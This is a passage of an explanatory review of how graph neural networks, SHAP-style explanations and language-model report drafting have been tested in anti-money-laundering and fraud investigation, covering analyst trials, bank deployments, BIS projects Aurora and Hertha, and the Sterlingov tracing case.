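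The triage model gets its graph information from computed features, not from a GNN. *LaundroGraph* (2022) presents a GNN intended to help analysts who review alerts. The GNN learns without labels by predicting which customers and transactions are linked in a real data set. At this task, it beat the best method that did not use the graph by 12 points of AUC. This result does not establish that the model helps investigators decide better or faster.

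### Fifty-two deposits at a crypto exchange

*The Shape of Money Laundering*, which introduced Elliptic2, includes the best-documented outside check of a GNN's alerts. Researchers from Elliptic, MIT and IBM trained a GNN called GLASS to classify small groups of linked Bitcoin wallets. A group counted as suspicious if it carried money from a known criminal source to a legitimate service. In the test data, GLASS caught 245 of 291 suspicious groups and raised 765 false alarms, so about one alert in four was correct.

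The researchers then ran GLASS on groups without labels and chose 52 that it had flagged and that ended in deposits at one cryptocurrency exchange. The exchange compared the receiving accounts with its own customer records:

| Result of the exchange's check | Accounts |
|---|---|
| Definitely associated with money laundering or fraud | 8 |
| Potentially involved in illicit activity, not confirmed | 6 |
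| No sign of illicit activity | 38 |

The exchange had linked less than 0.1% of its customers to laundering or fraud. The researchers compare this with 26.9% (14 of 52 accounts), but that figure includes the six unconfirmed accounts. The eight definite cases are 15%, still more than 150 times the exchange's usual rate. Some of the difference may come from the exchange looking harder at accounts already called suspicious, and 52 accounts at one company are a small sample.

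The exchange did not need an edge mask because suspicious groups contain fewer than four wallets on average, few enough to check directly, and customer records supplied independent evidence. The researchers also traced the money backwards and found that at least 60 flagged groups had received funds from a mixer, a service that hides the origin of coins. At least 20 had received funds from what the researchers believe is a Russian darknet market, and two from a Ponzi scheme in Panama.

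Many of the flagged groups contained "peeling chains", in which someone repeatedly splits off a small payment and moves the remainder to a new address. The researchers suggest that GLASS could detect these chains because the wallets in a chain tend to have the same number of links. This is plausible, since they gave GLASS no amounts or dates, but they did not test this idea with an explanation method. Peeling chains also have innocent uses, such as protecting privacy. *Identifying Money Laundering Subgraphs on the Blockchain* (2024) later reported better results on Elliptic2 and added a method that searches for new suspicious groups instead of classifying groups it is given.

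### Two trials with the same three analysts

The exchange's check tested the alerts, but to test explanations, researchers have to give analysts the same kind of case with and without them. *How can I choose an explainer?* (Jesus, Bento and colleagues, 2021) reports such a test with three professional fraud analysts who review purchases from an online retailer. The retailer's detector, a random forest, scores each purchase, and the analysts decide the cases where it is uncertain.

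The analysts worked in three stages, seeing first only the purchase data, then also the detector's score, and finally an explanation as well. Each explanation listed the six features that affected the score most, in red if they raised it and in green if they lowered it. The explanations came from SHAP, from TreeInterpreter (another method for tree models) or from LIME, which fits a simple model to the detector's behaviour around one case. The set of 1,300 purchases was designed to be half fraudulent.

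| What the analysts saw | Decisions | Accuracy | Fraud caught | Seconds per decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data only | 200 | 62.0% | 35.9% | 59.5 |
| Data and score | 200 | 51.0% | 25.0% | 44.6 |
| With LIME | 300 | 58.6% | 27.0% | 50.3 |
| With TreeInterpreter | 300 | 56.5% | 25.6% | 43.0 |
| With SHAP | 300 | 59.7% | 31.1% | 45.7 |

The score made the analysts 25% faster, but their accuracy fell to about chance. Adding explanations appeared to raise accuracy by 5 to 9 points, but none of these gains over the score alone was statistically significant, and the analysts were still less accurate than with the data alone.

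Part of the fall in accuracy comes from a difference between the samples. The published rates imply that 46% of the purchases in the first stage were fraudulent, against 53% in the second. The analysts approved most purchases, so they were less accurate on a sample with more fraud. If both samples had contained the same share of fraud, accuracy would have fallen by about 7 points between the first two stages instead of 11.

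Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues (2022), in *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable ML Methods*, repeated the experiment with the same three analysts, who now saw purchases that were new to them. They made it closer to the real job:

- They kept the true share of fraud among reviewed purchases, 15%.
- Analysts could send a doubtful purchase to a senior colleague, as they do at work.
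- Analysts made 500 decisions under each condition.
- Two extra conditions served as placebos. One showed random features, and the other showed meaningless ones, such as the seconds in the purchase time.

They also replaced accuracy with the share of possible revenue that wrong decisions cost the retailer:

revenue lost = (3 × value of missed fraud + 0.8 × value of wrongly refused purchases) / (4 × value of all legitimate purchases)

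The factor of 4 covers the current sale plus later purchases expected to total three times its value. A refused customer may pay another way or return later, so a wrong refusal costs only 0.8 times the purchase. On a 100-dollar purchase, a missed fraud costs 300 dollars and a wrong refusal costs 80 dollars.

| What the analysts saw | Revenue lost | Accuracy | Sent to a senior colleague | Seconds per decision |
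|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data only | 9.5% | 76.6% | 5.9% | 79.2 |
| Data and score | 8.9% | 82.2% | 2.2% | 51.3 |
| With SHAP | 9.7% | 81.9% | 3.2% | 67.3 |
| With TreeInterpreter | 10.0% | 80.9% | 2.8% | 65.6 |
| With LIME | 11.6% | 83.2% | 2.6% | 57.7 |
| With random features | 9.0% | 82.7% | 1.2% | 56.3 |
| With meaningless features | 9.7% | 81.2% | 1.6% | 62.2 |

The score again saved time, about 28 seconds per decision. Roughly 22 of those seconds came from fewer referrals to senior colleagues, each of which Amarasinghe et al. count as ten minutes. Analysts were slower with explanations than with the score alone, significantly so for SHAP and TreeInterpreter, and the explanations did not significantly change the revenue lost. The placebos did about as well as the real explanations.

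The analysts nevertheless felt better informed. They were sure of 24% of their decisions with the score alone and 36% with LIME, although LIME had the highest revenue loss of any condition. They trusted the placebos less but made much the same decisions with them. A bank that surveys its investigators about an explanation tool would therefore learn how confident the tool makes them, but in this trial confidence had no visible connection to how well they decided.

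### Why the two trials disagree

Amarasinghe and colleagues describe their conclusions as drastically different from those of the first trial. The reversal was in the effect of the score, which lowered accuracy by 11 points in the first trial and raised it by almost 6 in the second.

The share of fraud probably explains much of this. Analysts who are used to approving most purchases make many mistakes when half of the purchases are fraudulent, as in the first trial. With a true fraud rate of 15%, the same habit is usually right. Approving every purchase would have been about 85% accurate, better than the analysts did under any condition, so accuracy is a poor measure of their work.

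The two trials' results on explanations are more similar than they seem. Amarasinghe and colleagues say that explanations significantly improved accuracy in the first trial, but Jesus and colleagues, who ran it, report that the gain over the score alone was not significant. In both trials, most explanations slowed the analysts compared with the score alone. The evidence against a large benefit is therefore fairly consistent, although it comes from only three people at one company.

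Another weakness is that analysts in both trials always saw the data first and the explanations last, so practice could have made them faster in the later stages. The slowdown in the second trial is more convincing as a result, because practice should have worked against it. However, the placebo results are harder to interpret, because SHAP came first among the explanations and one placebo came last, when the analysts may have learned to ignore the extra panel.

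Neither trial tested an explanation that leads to new evidence. The listed features came from purchase data the analysts already had in front of them. In interviews afterwards, the analysts asked for more context, such as how the highlighted features related to past decisions, and for a screen that hid irrelevant details. An edge mask for B could let an investigator see A's transfers, which do not appear on B's statement. Seeing them might be worth the extra seconds, but no published trial appears to have tested this.

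### Trials from 2025 and 2026

Newer studies report larger benefits, but their comparisons are less careful. *Detection, Attribution, Narration* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system for finding money mules at the Singapore bank OCBC. LightGBM trees score each customer using 280 features, some describing the customer's links to others. SHAP selects the ten features that contribute most to the score, and a language model turns them into a short text for three full-time analysts.

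| | Old rules | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Alerts per month | 211 | 302 |
| Share that analysts confirmed as mules | 61% | 89% |
| Confirmed mules per month, approximately | 129 | 269 |

The number of confirmed mules roughly doubled, but the bank replaced the detector and the explanations at the same time, with no control group, so it is unclear how much each change contributed. The analysts who read the persuasive text also decided whether each alert was correct. If the text swayed them, the share of confirmed alerts would rise even when the detector was wrong. The result covers only one month.

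An early version of Zhang and colleagues' system showed analysts a chart of SHAP values, which they found slow to read because they had to know how the model defined its features. They preferred sentences, such as one describing a sudden rise in incoming money compared with the account's usual level.

Putting an explanation into sentences does not help if the underlying reason is poor. The model's most important feature overall was the customer's age, and older customers scored higher. This may reflect how often criminals recruit older people, but an investigator cannot give a customer's age as grounds for suspicion.

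*Detecting Corporate AI-Washing via Cross-Modal Semantic Inconsistency Learning* (2026) reports a better-designed study on the related task of identifying companies that exaggerate their use of AI. In a preregistered trial, the researchers randomly assigned 14 analysts from two provincial securities bureaus to use standard tools, either alone or with evidence reports from a detector. Analysts with the reports caught 28.3 percentage points more of the true cases and finished 43.1% faster, with no significant difference in false alarms. They particularly valued evidence about each claim rather than one verdict on the whole document.

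The comparison group had no detector, so the benefit may come from the detector's verdicts rather than the evidence behind them. The two trials with fraud analysts avoided this problem by including a condition that showed only the score. The study also reports that 92.9% of the analysts who received reports found them useful, which equals 13 of 14. But 14 was the size of the whole trial, and random assignment should have put some of those analysts in the comparison group.

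### Reports that software drafts

Investigators spend much of their time on a case writing, and language models can do part of that work. In *Co-Investigator AI* (2025), six investigators from a large financial technology company rated suspicious activity reports drafted by a language-model system. They rated the drafts 70% complete on average, and 87% for some types of crime, and put the time saved at 61%. These are the investigators' own ratings, and the researchers did not compare the time saved with how long reports take without the system.

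Drafts written by language models can read well and still be wrong. Zhang and colleagues asked evaluators to rate three language models on 20 alerts about confirmed mules, without telling them which model had written which text. The best model scored 4.20 out of 5 for factual accuracy and the worst 2.55. The most common errors were exaggerating SHAP values, sometimes tenfold, and misreading the ratio of incoming to outgoing money. The bank instructs the model to cite only the ten selected features and to name the features behind each warning sign, and staff check samples of the output. Because all 20 alerts concerned real mules, the test could not measure how convincingly a model would argue against an innocent customer.

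Sharma (2026), in *Toward Auditable Fraud Detection*, had a language model investigate simulated mobile payments on which a tree-based detector was uncertain. The language model could look up the payment, the detector's score and SHAP values, the surrounding graph, and similar past cases. On a sample with equal numbers of fraudulent and innocent payments, the language model was right in 65.0% of cases and the detector alone in 71.7%. In most of their disagreements, the language model replaced a correct decision with a wrong one, and it gave a coherent reason each time.

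Using templates avoids invented reasons, but the resulting text can still refer to evidence that does not exist, as in KONTOGRAPH's draft about "0 related payment(s)". A program can prevent this error by requiring every statement about payments to refer to at least one payment in the bank's records.

The same check would work on text from a language model. For B, software could compare every account, amount and date in the draft with the records, and reject the draft if any were wrong. It could not check a sentence such as "B knowingly received the proceeds of crime", because the payment records don't show what B knew, so an investigator has to judge that part.

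### Project Aurora and Project Hertha

Supervisors and central banks have also tested network analysis on simulated payments. The Bank for International Settlements, which serves central banks, published the results of Project Aurora in 2023. The project compared banks monitoring payments individually with institutions analysing them jointly, within one country and across borders. Its models included a GNN. Joint analysis of the network detected up to three times as much laundering as banks working alone with rules, and produced up to 80% fewer false alarms. These gains combine the effects of pooling data and replacing rules with machine learning.

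Project Hertha, which the same institution carried out with the Bank of England and published in 2025, simulated 308 million payments between 1.8 million accounts to test how much a payment system's operator could add to banks' own detection. With the operator's analysis, banks found 12% more illicit accounts, and the gain was 26% for patterns of crime that were new to the models.

Aurora's main results concern detection, whereas Hertha lists explainable algorithms among its conditions for success, along with labelled data and feedback from banks. To see why explanations matter, suppose that B's account in the worked example is at a different bank from the others. The operator of the payment system sees all six transfers but has no customer information about B. B's bank has that information but sees only the three incoming transfers, so it cannot check an alert from the operator unless the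 alert includes the payments from A. Neither project tested its explanations on investigators.

Žigman (2026), the head of Croatia's financial supervisor, writes in *Stronger cooperation on EU level has no alternative in money laundering fight* that explainability may be the hardest demand to meet when using AI against money laundering.

### Blockchain tracing in a US court

In *United States v. Sterlingov* (2024), a court examined tracing software. Prosecutors accused Roman Sterlingov of running Bitcoin Fog, a service that mixed its customers' bitcoin to hide where it came from. Part of their evidence came from Reactor, a program made by the company Chainalysis that groups Bitcoin addresses that appear to have the same owner.

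The defence asked the federal court in Washington to exclude this evidence, partly because nobody had established the program's error rate. US federal judges decide such requests by considering whether experts have tested a method, published it for review, measured its errors and set standards for its use, and whether others in the field accept it. No single factor is decisive. Judge Randolph Moss admitted the evidence in February 2024, giving weight to cases where outside records had confirmed the program's groupings. A jury convicted Sterlingov in March, and in November the judge sentenced him to twelve and a half years in prison.

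Reactor used clustering rules, not a GNN. Its best-known rule assumes that when one transaction spends coins from several addresses, the same person controls them all, because spending from an address requires its secret key. An opposing expert can understand this rule and look for exceptions, such as transactions in which several people combine their payments. Investigators who seize a criminal service's computers can also check Reactor's groupings against the service's real addresses.

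An opposing expert could not test a GNN explanation as directly as a stated rule, because an edge mask does not state one. The expert would have to ask how often the method selects the right payments in cases with known answers. The available figures would help the defence. On simulated laundering, GNNExplainer's selections for the best detector had an average overlap of 21% with the true ring. Prosecutors would have little reason to rely on the mask, since they could show the jury the bank records of the six transfers.

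There is no public record of a court or regulator accepting a GNN's explanation as evidence or as proof that a bank had met its duties. The closest examples are companies' own checks, such as approval by ICBC's experts and ratings by eBay's annotators. Suspicious activity reports are confidential, so a financial intelligence unit may have received reports that began with a GNN's explanation without this becoming public.
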